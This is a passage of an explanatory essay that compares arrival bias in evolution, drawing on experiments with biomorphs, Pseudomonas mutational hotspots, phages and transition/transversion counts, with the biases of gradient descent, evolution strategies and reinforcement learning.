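In biomorphs, the ninth gene explains much of the preference for simple forms. With only a few rounds of branching, the figure doesn't use some of the other genes, so those genes can change without affecting it. In the team's simplified model, each extra round up to the fourth brings two more genes into use and so divides the number of genotypes per form by 49. A form has about 33,600 genotypes with two rounds, 686 with three, 14 with four and only two with five or more. But the preference remained, though weaker, when the researchers held the ninth gene fixed. Many combinations of overlapping lines can produce the same simple form, such as a single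 vertical line.

To see whether this bias could outweigh selection, they simulated 500 biomorphs that could evolve into either of two fitter forms. Mutations from the starting form produced the common form 0.97% of the time and the rarer one 0.019% of the time, a ratio of about 51 to 1. The rarer form was always the fitter of the two, but it seldom reached fixation first at any of the advantages tested. It usually spread when it did appear, so it lost mainly because it appeared too late. It appeared slightly more often when the common form had a small advantage, because the common form then took longer to spread. Increasing the rarer form's advantage didn't make it appear sooner.

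Most of the biomorphs that Dawkins printed in his book are complex, and Martin's team estimates that each has only about two genotypes, so there is little or no bias among them. Evolution can also produce complex organisms despite a bias towards simple forms. Each complex form may be unlikely, but there are so many of them that a mutation may still be more likely to produce a complex form than a simple one.

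Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested whether simplicity can also predict what a mutation will produce from a known starting form. Their upper limit on the probability of a new form depends on how much extra information is needed to describe that form given the old one, so it allows high probabilities only for forms that are simple or similar to the old one. They tested this limit on models of daily biological rhythms, gene networks, seal teeth, clusters of proteins and protein folding. The predicted bias appeared in all of them except perhaps the protein-folding model, but the limit rarely met all three of their standards of accuracy.

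### Rugged landscapes that are easy to climb

A fitness landscape assigns each genotype a fitness, pictured as a height. In a rugged landscape with many peaks, a population on a low peak has to pass through less fit genotypes to reach a higher one, and selection opposes those steps. The RNA and biomorph simulations both relied on such a trap, since the common form could not mutate directly into the fitter one. The biomorph simulation also made every form lethal except the starting form and the two fitter ones.

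Real fitness landscapes may have fewer traps. Martin and colleagues cite 2022 work by Sam Greenbury and others showing that neutral mutations, which leave the phenotype unchanged, make it easier to find a path without valleys in molecular genotype-phenotype maps. In 2023, Andrei Papkou and others described a landscape that was rugged yet easy to climb.

A biomorph shaped like a beetle shows why neutral mutations help. The shortest route from a dot to the beetle takes 13 mutations. Martin's team also looked for the route with the fewest changes of form, which includes neutral mutations and passes through far fewer intermediate forms. Each change of form could lower fitness. If each had an even chance of raising it, fitness would rise at every change about once in 8,000 times on a route with 13 changes, and once in 16 on a route with four.

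If landscapes like this are common in nature, a population that first settles on a common form may later move to a fitter one. This weakens the claim that arrival bias determines where evolution ends, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a rare form. Dingle and colleagues argue that a population needs orders of magnitude more time for each modest increase in the number of RNA shapes it finds. An uphill path is of little use if the environment changes before the population can complete one of its steps.

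Mutation bias also affects how easy a landscape is to climb. Cano and colleagues describe simulations on measured landscapes for short DNA sequences that regulatory proteins bind. These landscapes were easiest to climb when the mutation bias favoured the kinds of change found along the uphill paths. Populations then had more uphill paths available, so it was harder to predict which one each population would take.

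A fixed landscape has only one peak if the effect of each mutation doesn't depend on the others. Mutation bias can then change the route to the peak and how long it takes, but every population eventually gets there. When the effects of mutations depend on one another, the bias may also change which peak the population reaches.

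## Do living populations take the most frequent mutation or the fittest?

In the RNA and biomorph simulations, researchers set both how often each variant arose and how fit it was. In living populations, a mutation that repeatedly takes over might be the fittest one available or just the one that arises most often. One way to find out is to change how often particular mutations arise, without changing their effects on the organism, and see whether the population evolves differently.

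### Changing the supply of mutations

Repair proteins catch most of the errors that bacteria make when they copy their DNA. Strains called mutators lack one of these proteins, so they produce many more mutations, mostly of a particular kind. Cano and colleagues describe an experiment in which Alejandro Couce and others exposed 192 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. Some populations came from an ordinary strain and the rest from two mutators. One mutator mostly swaps A with G and C with T, while the other mostly turns A into C and T into G. Populations from each mutator tended to become resistant through the kind of mutation that their strain produces most often.

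A mutator makes errors all over its genome. Horton, Flanagan and colleagues (2021), in *A mutational hotspot that determines highly repeatable evolution can be built*, changed the mutation rate at a single position. They used strains of the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that could not swim because they lacked a working copy of the gene that switches on the flagellum, the cell's propeller. On soft agar, a jelly thin enough to swim through, these bacteria use up the food around them and starve. Any mutant that regains swimming spreads into fresh food.

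In one strain, 23 of 24 populations on a poor medium regained swimming through the same mutation, a change from A to C at position 289 of the gene *ntrB*. A closely related strain used many different mutations. Near position 289, the two strains' versions of the gene differ in six letters that don't affect the protein, because different three-letter stretches of DNA can code for the same amino acid. When the researchers gave the first strain the other strain's six letters, the share of populations using the A-to-C mutation fell from over 95% to zero. The reverse swap raised it from zero to 80% in the second strain.

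The most common mutant was no better than its closest competitors. When the team mixed it with two other *ntrB* mutants in equal numbers, it led the spreading edge in four of 15 trials, while the others led in eight and three. When they added it three or six hours after the others, it never led. The first mutant to swim therefore has a large advantage, and in the original strain the first was nearly always the one with the change at position 289.

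Horton, Cherry and colleagues (2025), in *GnT Motifs Can Increase T:A→G:C Mutation Rates Over 1000-fold in Bacteria*, found why this position mutates so often. On the opposite DNA strand, it is a T that follows four Gs, and copying errors often turn such a T into another G. In *Salmonella*, this error occurred at about six to more than 1,100 times the usual rate after four Gs, depending on the letters on either side. Shepherd, Horton and Taylor (2022), in *A Near-Deterministic Mutational Hotspot in Pseudomonas fluorescens*, found that the gene's location in the genome and the strand it lies on also affect how often this position mutates.

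### A fast mutation against a better one

Because the hotspot mutation was about as good as its rivals, these experiments couldn't show whether a frequent mutation can win when better ones exist. Flanagan, Horton and Taylor (2023), in *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments*, tested this with the strain that naturally lacks the hotspot and a copy to which the group had added it. The two strains differ only in the six silent letters and grow equally fast. The researchers let both evolve on a rich medium with several sources of nitrogen and on a poor one with only ammonium.

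| | Hotspot strain | Strain without the hotspot |
|---|---|---|
| Days to regain swimming, rich medium | 2–6 | 3–9 |
| Days to regain swimming, poor medium | 2–6 | 3–13 |
| Usual mutations, rich medium | Position 289 of *ntrB* | Various changes in *glnA* (20 of 27) |
| Usual mutations, poor medium | Position 289 of *ntrB* | Various changes in *ntrB* (12 of 21) |

Without the hotspot, the outcome depended on the medium, whereas the hotspot strain evolved the same mutation on both the rich and the poor medium. The gene *glnA* encodes an enzyme that cells need to use ammonium. Damaging it probably restores swimming by activating a nitrogen-control protein that can replace the missing flagellum switch. This does little harm on the rich medium, where cells have other sources of nitrogen, but can leave them unable to grow on the poor one. Of 21 mutants that had evolved on the rich medium, 17 could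 not swim on the poor one, and 12 of those 17 had *glnA* mutations.

To compare the mutations, the team measured how far each mutant swam in 24 hours. On the rich medium, nearly all the alternatives that had evolved there did about as well as the hotspot mutant or worse. On the poor medium, the hotspot strain regained swimming sooner, but 13 of the 16 alternatives that had evolved there swam further than the hotspot mutant.

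The researchers then put equal numbers of non-swimming cells with and without the hotspot on the same plate and waited for one of the strains to evolve swimming. On the rich medium, the hotspot strain was alone at the leading edge in all six trials. On the poor medium, it led in five of six, and in the sixth both strains began to swim at about the same time.

The result changed when both mutations were present from the start. The team mixed the hotspot mutant with the fastest alternative, another *ntrB* mutant, and after more than a week the alternative was more common on both media. A second fast alternative ended up less common than the hotspot mutant on the rich medium and about equally common on the poor one. The reversal with the fastest mutant matches Stoltzfus's comparison of a buffet with a sushi conveyor belt.

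This is the most direct evidence that a population can settle on a frequent mutation when it could have evolved a better one, but it covers a short period. The researchers sampled each plate soon after swimming appeared, so they didn't test whether a better mutation would later arise among the hotspot mutants and replace them. An early start also helps more in soft agar than in a well-stirred flask, because the first swimmers occupy the fresh food. Distance swum is only part of fitness, although the fastest alternative also grew much better than the hotspot mutant in shaken liquid culture with the poor medium.

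### The commonest outcome is often not the fittest

A built-in hotspot is an extreme case, so it matters whether ordinary differences in mutation rate have similar effects. Cano and colleagues describe a study by Craig MacLean and others in which 284 cultures of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. The researchers identified 35 different resistance mutations in one gene and measured the fitness advantage of each, as well as the mutation rates of 11.

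The mutation rates varied 30-fold, but the selection coefficients only ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. Haldane's approximation for the chance of fixation, 2s, doesn't work for advantages this large, but a fuller formula, 1 − e⁻²ˢ, gives chances of 0.45 and 0.83 at the two ends of the range. Under the origin-fixation formula, mutation could therefore change how often an outcome occurs by a factor of 30, and selection by a factor of less than two.

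The data fit this prediction. Each outcome's frequency was roughly proportional to its mutation rate, and the two most common outcomes had middling fitness. Mutation rate and fitness were uncorrelated, so fitness differences can't explain the pattern. The main weakness is that the evidence comes from only 11 mutations.

Viruses that infect bacteria, called phages, gave a similar result. Darin Rokyta and others adapted 20 populations of the phage φX174 until each had gained one beneficial mutation. The most common mutation took over in six populations but was the fourth fittest. A model that combined the measured fitness values with estimated mutation rates predicted the outcomes better than one that assumed equal rates. Andrew Sackman and others later repeated the experiment with three more phages, and the most common mutation was not the most beneficial in any of the four.

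Inside the human body, too, a mutation that arises often can become more common than a fitter one. Blood-forming cells sometimes acquire a mutation that makes them outgrow their neighbours. According to Cano and colleagues, the most common such mutation in the most frequently affected gene changes one amino acid from arginine to histidine. A change to cysteine at the same position gives the cells a larger growth advantage, but it arises less often. In chronic myelogenous leukaemia, how often a mutation arises also predicts the frequency of resistance to the drug imatinib better than its effect on fitness does.

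### Transitions and transversions

Few studies measure the fitness and mutation rate of each possible change, so researchers often rely on a bias that is easy to detect, the bias of mutation toward transitions. A transition swaps A with G or C with T, and a transversion is any other change of one DNA letter. Each letter can undergo one transition and two transversions, so if all changes were equally likely, there would be one transition for every two transversions. In most species, mutation produces two to five times as many transitions as this ratio implies.

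Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017), in *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, checked whether adaptive changes show the same excess. They collected amino acid changes that had evolved independently at least twice and had evidence of a benefit besides the repetition itself. The ten natural cases include insects that can eat poisonous plants such as milkweed, birds that live at high altitude, mammals that echolocate, and weeds that survive herbicides. The table adds Sackman's phages and two collections of antibiotic-resistance mutations that Joshua Payne and others analysed in the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. The last column gives the ratio of transitions to transversions divided by the expected ratio of 1 to 2.

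| Adaptive changes | Transitions | Transversions | Excess over 1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four phages, 20 populations each | 74 | 6 | 25 times |
| Five laboratory systems, repeated changes | 304 | 85 | 7.2 times |
| Ten natural cases, repeated changes | 132 | 99 | 2.7 times |
| Tuberculosis, first collection | 1,755 | 1,020 | 3.4 times |
| Tuberculosis, second collection | 1,771 | 900 | 3.9 times |

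The first two rows overlap slightly because both include φX174 experiments by Rokyta's group. Among the natural cases, HIV drug resistance contributes 41 transitions and four transversions. Without it, there are 91 transitions and 95 transversions, still about twice the expected ratio.

Counting only repeated changes probably exaggerates the effect. If one rare change arises three times as often as another, it is about nine times as likely to turn up twice. Sackman's data don't have this problem, but their excess of transitions is far larger than the usual mutation bias. These phages may have an unusually strong bias, or selection may also have favoured the transitions.

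Transitions could be common among adaptive changes because they are fitter. Stoltzfus and McCandlish note that laboratory measurements show hardly any overall difference in fitness between transitions and transversions, but that these studies can't rule out a difference among the rare beneficial mutations. The tuberculosis data avoid this problem. The amino acid methionine can change to isoleucine through one transition or either of two transversions, and all three produce the same protein, so selection on the protein can't favour the transition. One collection contained 88 transitions and 49 transversions, and the other contained 96 and 39, roughly four times the expected ratio.

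Another worry is that some of the changes weren't adaptive. Harmless mutations also show the transition bias, and they can spread by chance or alongside a beneficial one. Stoltzfus and McCandlish calculated how many changes would have to be wrongly counted as adaptive to produce their result. Even if every error were a transition, it would take errors in more than half of the 63 distinct changes in the laboratory data and about a quarter of the 55 in the natural data. That many errors are very unlikely in the laboratory data. They also seem unlikely in the natural data, because each change there has its own genetic or experimental evidence, but there is more room for doubt.

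Birds that live at high altitude show the effect of a different bias. In birds and mammals, a C followed by a G mutates unusually often. Jay Storz and others compared the haemoglobin of 35 pairs of high- and low-altitude bird populations. They found ten amino acid changes that probably helped the blood bind oxygen in thin air. Six came from mutations at these sites, compared with about one expected by chance.

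### The coefficient β

Transitions and transversions are only two broad classes, and the mutation rates within each class also differ. Cano and others therefore measured the influence of all six kinds of single-letter change at once (there are six, not twelve, because a change on one strand of DNA also changes the other). Their coefficient, β, is the 0-to-1 scale from the protein simulations described earlier, and it works as an exponent:

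expected number of adaptive changes ∝ (mutation rate)^β

Suppose one kind of mutation arises four times as often as another, and both kinds offer the same number of opportunities for adaptation. If β is 1, the first kind should account for four times as many adaptive changes as the second. If β is 0.5, it should account for twice as many, and if β is 0, mutation rates make no difference.

β was close to 1 and clearly different from 0 in tuberculosis bacteria evolving antibiotic resistance, and in *E. coli* and baker's yeast adapting to laboratory conditions. These estimates used mutation rates from separate studies. The transition bias alone didn't account for the effect.

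Fitness can still matter when β is 1. Every mutation in the data had already passed through selection, and β compares whole classes of mutations, so fitness differences within a class can average out. β can also miss much of the influence of mutation, because a model with only six rates captures less than half of the variation between individual sites. For example, it would not detect the *Pseudomonas* hotspot.

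In the protein simulations, β fell to 0 once new mutations were plentiful. *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution* likewise reports no effect of mutation bias on the chance of reaching the highest peak when many mutations compete. But β was still near 1 in laboratory populations of *E. coli* and yeast, where beneficial mutants often compete. Competition may remove the effect of mutation bias only when it is intense. The three estimates come from different species and conditions, so they don't test how β changes as the mutation supply increases. Testing that would take an experiment that varied population size or mutation rate in one species.

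### Reversing the bias

A population with a long-standing mutation bias should eventually use up the beneficial mutations of the type it produces most. If it mostly produces transitions, it will find and fix many of the beneficial ones, while beneficial transversions remain untried. Suppose that 1% of possible transitions and 4% of possible transversions would still be beneficial. Then 1.1% of mutations would be beneficial in a strain whose mutations were 97% transitions, compared with 3.9% in a strain whose mutations were 98% transversions.

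*Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) tested this prediction in *E. coli*. In an ordinary strain, about 54% of single-letter mutations are transitions, compared with 33% without bias. The researchers deleted repair genes to make six more strains, which ranged from 97% transitions to 98% transversions. They then grew many lines of each strain, repeatedly restarting each line from one randomly chosen colony so that selection had little chance to remove bad mutations or spread good ones. They picked 694 lines with exactly one new mutation, about 100 per strain, and measured their growth rates in two media.

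The share of beneficial mutations was about 2.5 to 12 times as high in the strains biased towards transversions as in those biased towards transitions. Across all the strains pooled together, transversions were on average more beneficial than transitions. At least in *E. coli*, this weakens the idea that transitions are common among adaptive changes because they are fitter.

Some results don't fit the prediction. Reversing the strains' bias between mutations towards G or C and those towards A or T should also have helped, but it had no detectable effect. Three strains with faults in the same repair system had almost the same transition bias but different shares of beneficial mutations in one medium. Deleting a repair gene may therefore change the fitness effects of later mutations in ways unrelated to the bias.

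The experiment by Sane and colleagues shows that a shift in mutation bias changes which beneficial mutations are available. But they measured the growth of single mutants and did not let the strains compete or adapt, so the effect on later evolution is still a prediction. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, nevertheless regard the experiment as direct support for the claim that such a shift can redirect adaptation.

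### Which kinds of adaptation the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from the first beneficial step under strong selection, such as resistance to a drug or escape from starvation. Very strong selection reduces the effect of differences in fitness, because even a mediocre mutant is likely to survive. In the rifampicin study, the mutants' fitness advantages varied threefold, but their chances of fixation varied less than twofold. If the advantages had been a tenth as large, the chances would have varied almost threefold, still much less than the 30-fold range in mutation rates. But other populations may have larger differences in fitness or smaller differences in mutation rate.

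Researchers can't yet say how common such cases are. Cano and colleagues point out that most experiments on adaptation never identified the mutations responsible, and that the ones that did usually had too few populations for a strong test. Studies of natural adaptation rarely have measurements of both mutation rates and fitness. The natural cases come mainly from animals and plants, while the laboratory cases come mainly from bacteria and phages, so the weaker transition excess in nature could be due to the organisms rather than the setting.

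Much adaptation may not depend on new mutations. A large population already contains many genetic variants, and when conditions change, selection can increase the frequency of those that have become useful. Mutation bias should then matter much less, as it did in Stoltzfus's simulations when both variants were present from the start. Laboratory experiments usually exclude existing variation by starting from a single clone, and Stoltzfus and McCandlish deliberately left out changes that populations might have inherited from a shared ancestor. Their data therefore show that mutation bias influences adaptation from new mutations, but not what share of all adaptation starts that way.

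## How does the bias of training differ from mutation bias?

Mutation produces changes whether or not they help, and selection then keeps or removes them. Mutation bias affects which changes selection can act on. Gradient descent computes each step from the loss, so the step already points towards an improvement. The bias in training comes from which improvements have large gradients, how fast the network learns each one, and where training starts.

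The difference matters most for rare improvements. Suppose a population of 1,000 would benefit from a mutation that arises with a chance of one in a billion per individual per generation. The mutation will take about a million generations to appear, and doubling its benefit won't make it appear sooner. In gradient descent, the first step includes some movement even in a direction with a tiny slope, and doubling the slope doubles that movement.

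In the two-layer linear network described earlier, a pattern of strength 1 takes 5.75 units of time to learn if it starts at 0.001 and 9.2 units if it starts at 0.000001. A starting value 1,000 times smaller makes learning take 60% longer, whereas a mutation rate 1,000 times lower makes the wait 1,000 times longer.

Training gets stuck when the gradient is exactly zero. If both weights for a pattern start at zero, the network never learns that pattern, however strong it is. Parities of many bits are close to this case, because the useful part of the gradient is too small to distinguish from minor errors.

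Both processes also depend on partial progress. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, adapts an example from Richard Dawkins about a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. At one guess per second, finding the whole combination at once would take about 10²⁵ years. If each correct letter stays in place, finding it takes about ten minutes, even when the letters must be found in order. The staircase function was easier to learn than the product of its inputs for a similar reason.

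Arthur counts SGD as a form of cumulative selection because the weights vary, some settings of the weights last longer than others, and each setting resembles the previous one. He accepts the objection that the gradient biases this variation, and compares it to selective breeding. But unlike gradient descent, a breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear.

### Lande's equation

The mathematics of evolution and training can look much more alike than this. Quantitative genetics studies traits such as height, which vary continuously and usually depend on many genes. In the 1970s, Russell Lande published an equation for how the average traits of a population change in one generation:

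change in mean traits = G × selection gradient

The selection gradient gives, for each trait, the rate at which the logarithm of mean fitness would rise as the trait's average increased. The genetic covariance matrix G describes how much heritable variation each trait has and how the traits vary together. The kernel equation has the same form, with the neural tangent kernel K in place of G and the loss gradient in place of the selection gradient.

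For example, suppose two traits each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.99. If the selection gradient is 0.1 for both, each trait's average rises by 0.199. If it is 0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second, the first average rises by 0.001 and the second falls by 0.001. The two similar images in the kernel example had the same matrix, and the network learned their average 199 times as fast as their difference.

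But G describes variation that the population already has. Lande's equation therefore applies to Stoltzfus's buffet, where all the variants are already present and mutation bias has little effect. It doesn't predict how long a population will wait for a variant that none of its members carry yet.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, derives optimizers from equations of this kind. The model is an asexual population whose genotypes are lists of continuous numbers, like a network's weights. Mutations are equally likely in every direction, and a genotype's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. If the genotypes form a small bell-shaped cloud, the centre of the cloud moves each generation by approximately

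V × gradient of log fitness

V is the variance of the cloud, and it acts as the learning rate. Selection moves the cloud faster in directions where it is wider.

The descendants of a single individual start with no variance, so selection can't move their average in the first generation. If mutation adds a variance of μ² per generation, the average moves by μ² and then 2μ² times the gradient in the next two generations. The descendants eventually spread too widely for the approximation to hold, so the simulation continues with a randomly chosen part of them. This choice shifts the average at random, which corresponds to genetic drift, and the variance of the shift equals the variance removed.

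With this noise added, SGD and approximations to several more elaborate methods become simulations of such a population. Adam does too, but only if its momentum term is changed. Grimmer's result connects optimizers to natural selection, but we can learn little from it about mutation bias, which the model leaves out. The model also treats the population as a continuous distribution. After one round of mutation, every genotype is present at some density, so a rare variant starts with a tiny share of the population and there is no wait for it to appear.

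Grimmer illustrates this with a maze whose corridors all have the same fitness and whose exit leads to higher fitness. The population as a whole spreads along the corridors and reaches the exit at a predictable time, while a single lineage has to wander out by chance. Plain gradient descent would never leave its starting point, because the gradient in the corridors is zero.

### Very small mutations

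In another proof of equivalence, mutations arise one at a time and a single network either keeps or rejects each one. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, study the following procedure:

1. Add a small random number, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, to every weight.
2. If the loss doesn't rise, keep the change.
3. If the loss rises by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise undo it. A larger β makes the rule stricter.
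4. Repeat.

Although the procedure never computes a gradient, when the mutations are very small the weights follow gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random noise. Over a short enough distance, the loss is almost linear, so about half of all random changes reduce it. The acceptance rule favours these changes, and their parts perpendicular to the gradient cancel out on average.

If the rule rejects every change that raises the loss, the average step still points along the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

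Whitelam and colleagues tested this on a network with 90 parameters that had to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 runs closely followed gradient descent. The match also held for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters.

The proof allows each weight to have its own mutation size. For finite β, the learning rate for weight i is βσᵢ²/2, so a weight whose mutations are twice as large learns four times as fast. In the two-weight model with x = (1, 2) and a correct answer of 5, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 2), and so does the average run with equal mutation sizes. If mutations to w₁ are twice as large as those to w₂, the average run ends at (2.5, 1.25). In this limit, a bias in mutation corresponds directly to training with a separate learning rate for each weight. Adam does something similar when it rescales the step for each weight.

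Even here, a single run may end at a different solution from gradient descent. In the two-weight model, gradient descent never changes 2w₁ − w₂. Mutations usually do, and the acceptance rule has no influence on this quantity because it doesn't affect the loss. With a σ of 0.01 for both weights, 10,000 accepted mutations typically shift it by about 2.2 in either direction. A population drifts among genotypes with equal fitness in much the same way.

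As mutations get larger, the slope at the current weights becomes a poor predictor of the loss after a mutation, because the curvature that the proof leaves out starts to matter. Whitelam's team found that the network could still learn, but the average run no longer followed gradient descent. With even larger mutations, the network could not learn in any practical amount of time.

Mutations in DNA can't be made arbitrarily small. The hotspot mutation in *Pseudomonas* changes an A to a C, and there is no smaller version of that change. Many single-letter changes are harmful or have no effect, so a population may have few beneficial ones to find. The equivalence therefore fails when arrival bias matters most.

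Grimmer objects instead that the acceptance rule comes from statistical physics, not population genetics. In a real population, chance eliminates most beneficial mutations while they are still rare, but Whitelam's procedure keeps every improvement.

### How often does a random change help?

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts instead from a biological model developed by John Gillespie and Allen Orr. In this model, selection is strong and mutations are rare enough that each one spreads or disappears before the next matters. The corresponding algorithm tries several random changes to the weights and adopts the best one if it is an improvement, never averaging changes together.

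If the loss is smooth and the gradient isn't zero, this choice approaches the SGD step as the number of tries goes to infinity and the size of the changes goes to zero. Among very short steps of the same length, the one directly down the gradient lowers the loss most, and with endless tries the algorithm will find it.

In a network with many weights, random mutation won't come close to the direction of the gradient step in a realistic number of tries. With three weights, 6.7% of random directions lie within 30 degrees of the gradient step. With 100 weights, the share is less than one in 10³⁰. Kucharavy and colleagues call getting that close unrealistic in any network with more than 100 weights.

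But training doesn't need the exact direction. The team found that SGD steps computed from different batches of four images were typically about 80 degrees apart, so many different directions can help. With 20 tries per step, their algorithm trained a network of 9,854 weights to recognize more than 60% of handwritten digits after 800 steps. This is far better than guessing but well below what gradient training usually achieves on these images.

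They also found that about half of random changes improved a network at a random starting point, but none did once training had reached an optimum. When the network then had to learn digits it had not seen before, the pattern resembled the Gillespie–Orr model, in which most available changes are harmful or neutral and a few are beneficial.

These measurements help explain why evolution and training can look alike in one setting but not in another. A blind search from random weights finds an improvement on about half its tries, so the supply of improvements hardly limits it. In a well-adapted organism, or a trained network given a new task, few changes help. A blind search may take a long time to find one, whereas gradient descent can compute a helpful direction immediately.

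### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy tries many random variations of a network's weights, measures the reward of each, and moves the weights towards the variations that did best. It resembles finite differences, a standard way of estimating a slope that changes x by a tiny amount ε and calculates (f(x + ε) − f(x)) / ε. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) argues that finite differences improve the reward of a single setting of the weights, while an evolution strategy improves the average reward of all the variations.

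For example, suppose a landscape has two bell-shaped peaks, a narrow one with height 2 and width 0.1 and a broad one with height 1 and width 1. A cloud with a standard deviation of 0.3 has an average reward of 0.63 when centred on the narrow peak and 0.96 when centred on the broad one, so the broad peak scores higher under the evolution strategy despite being lower. If the standard deviation is only 0.01, the averages are 1.99 for the narrow peak and 1.00 for the broad one, so the narrow peak scores higher.

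Lehman and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with finite differences in simple landscapes. On a ridge that narrowed as it rose, an evolution strategy with a wide cloud of variations stopped early, while finite differences climbed the whole way. A wide cloud could also cross a gap with no reward, because some of its variations had already landed on the far side. Finite differences needed momentum to cross the gap, but enough momentum to do so also made them run further out over a cliff with nothing beyond it, which the evolution strategy didn't do.

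The team then trained networks of about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid robot walk. Random changes to the weights did much less damage to networks trained with an evolution strategy than to those trained with a policy gradient method, which follows an estimated gradient of the reward.

This preference resembles the survival of the flattest rather than the arrival of the frequent. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that evolution strategies and finite differences converge despite their different goals. They say this explains why others had found the two methods so similar.

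### Matching the biases

The parameter-function map corresponds to phenotype bias rather than mutation bias, because it makes some functions more likely even when every setting of the weights is equally likely. The closest counterpart of mutation bias is the unequal mutation sizes in Whitelam's proof, which act as separate learning rates.

However, phenotype bias and the parameter-function map affect the outcome differently. A form with 1,000 times as many genotypes tends to arise about 1,000 times as often, since mutation samples from the available changes. Gradient descent doesn't sample solutions in proportion to their volume. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, for example, SGD with a standard starting scale found more accurate networks than guessing weights until they fit. The parameter-function map still affects where training starts and which solutions lie nearby, but it doesn't determine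 how often training reaches each solution, as it would with guessing.

### Reinforcement learning has to wait for answers

Reinforcement learning comes closest to having an arrival bias, since the model can learn only from the answers it produces. Suppose a model chooses among several options and has an adjustable score z for each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(a) = e^z(a) / Σ e^z(b)

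The sum runs over all the options b. If r(b) is the reward for option b, the average reward is R = Σ p(b)·r(b). Raising the score of option a slightly raises its own probability at a rate of p(a)·(1 − p(a)), and lowers the probability of each other option b at a rate of p(a)·p(b). Adding up the effects on the average reward gives the gradient for the score of a:

p(a)·r(a) − p(a)·R = p(a)·(r(a) − R)

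Suppose the average reward is 0.5. Option A has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 0.6, while option B has a probability of 0.000001 and a reward of 1.

| | Probability | Reward above average | Expected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Option B | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |

B is the better option, but training initially gives A 2,000 times as much total reinforcement. Training reinforces B five times as strongly as A per sample, but the model samples A 10,000 times as often. As in the origin-fixation formula, the total is the product of how often an option appears and how strongly training reinforces it each time.

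In practice, RL estimates this gradient from a limited number of answers. With 1,000 answers per step, the model produces A about ten times per step and B about once in 1,000 steps. Until B appears, its reward has no effect on training, so raising that reward wouldn't make B appear sooner.

The policy gradient formula puts rare options at a greater disadvantage than natural selection does once all the variants are present. If A and B were variants in a population with the same starting shares as before and growth rates of 0.6 and 1, the ratio of B to A would grow as e^(0.4t), and B would catch up after about 23 units of time. Under the policy gradient, B's score at first rises far more slowly than A's, so B falls further behind. This happens even when the expected gradient is calculated exactly, because the factor p(a) remains.

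This is one reason RL often strengthens answers the starting model already gave. It also fits the finding in RL's Razor that RL tends to end near its starting policy. Revealing part of a correct answer, as in the chain of parities, helps in the same way as raising a mutation rate.

The calculation treats every option as separate, but a language model's answers are not. Suppose a correct answer requires six independent choices, each with a probability of 0.1. The model will produce that answer once in a million attempts. If training on related problems raises each probability to 0.5, the model will produce it once in 64 attempts, even if it has never done so before. So an answer's initial probability doesn't determine how long RL takes to find it.

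### How the biases change

Each bias can change over time, but for different reasons. The table compares the two biases in evolution with those of gradient descent on fixed examples and RL on sampled answers.

| | Source of variation | Relation to the objective | What weakens the bias | How the bias changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation bias | Copying errors, some kinds more common than others | Mutations arise whether or not they help | A large supply of new mutants, or useful variants already present | Changes in repair genes or nearby DNA letters |
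| Phenotype bias | Mutations, with more genotypes for some forms than for others | The map from genotype to form doesn't depend on current fitness | The same conditions, as long as they make rare forms available | The population moves to new genotypes, or development evolves |
| Gradient descent on fixed examples | Steps computed from the loss, with some noise from random batches | Each step depends directly on the loss | Longer training, or an optimizer that evens out learning speeds | The kernel moves as the network learns features |
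| RL on sampled answers | Answers sampled from the current model | Sampling ignores the reward of the next answer but reflects earlier rewards | More samples, better exploration or partly revealed answers | Every update changes the sampling probabilities |

When a model samples a good answer during RL, training makes that answer more likely next time. Mutation lacks this feedback, because the spread of a beneficial mutation makes its carriers more common but doesn't make the same mutation occur more often. The *E. coli* results of Sane and colleagues suggest that the beneficial mutations still available may even be mostly of the rarer kinds.

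Evolution might still shape the supply of variation in a useful way, an idea called selection for selectability. Suppose the climate alternates between cold periods, which favour large animals with thick fur, and warm ones, which favour small animals with thin fur. In one lineage, a single mutation changes both traits together. In another, each trait needs its own mutation. The first lineage adapts sooner after every change in the climate, and its average advantage is

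fitness lost while poorly adapted × time saved per change / time between changes

If one lineage adapts 50 generations sooner than another after an environmental change that comes every 1,000 generations, and being poorly adapted reduces fitness by 2%, the faster lineage has an average advantage of 0.1%. Over many cycles, selection could favour a genome whose common mutations match the common changes in the environment. G in Lande's equation would come to have more variation in directions that are often useful. Feature learning changes the kernel in a similar way, so the network more quickly learns patterns that fit the data.

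The main objection from biology is that selection acts on present differences in fitness, so a gene that only makes later mutations more useful gives its carrier no advantage. Sexual reproduction can also separate the gene from the mutations it helped to produce, so it may not spread with them. Genes that make later mutations more useful probably spread mostly because they are also directly beneficial, or because they are nearly neutral and spread by chance. Selection for this effect is more plausible in asexual organisms under strong selection, since the gene and the later mutations stay together. Biologists have few measurements of how G changes over time, so it is hard to say how often this happens.

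In a weaker version of the idea, a population that drifts among genotypes with the same form comes within one mutation of a wider range of new forms. If some of these forms later become useful, the population can adapt faster, even though selection favoured only present fitness.

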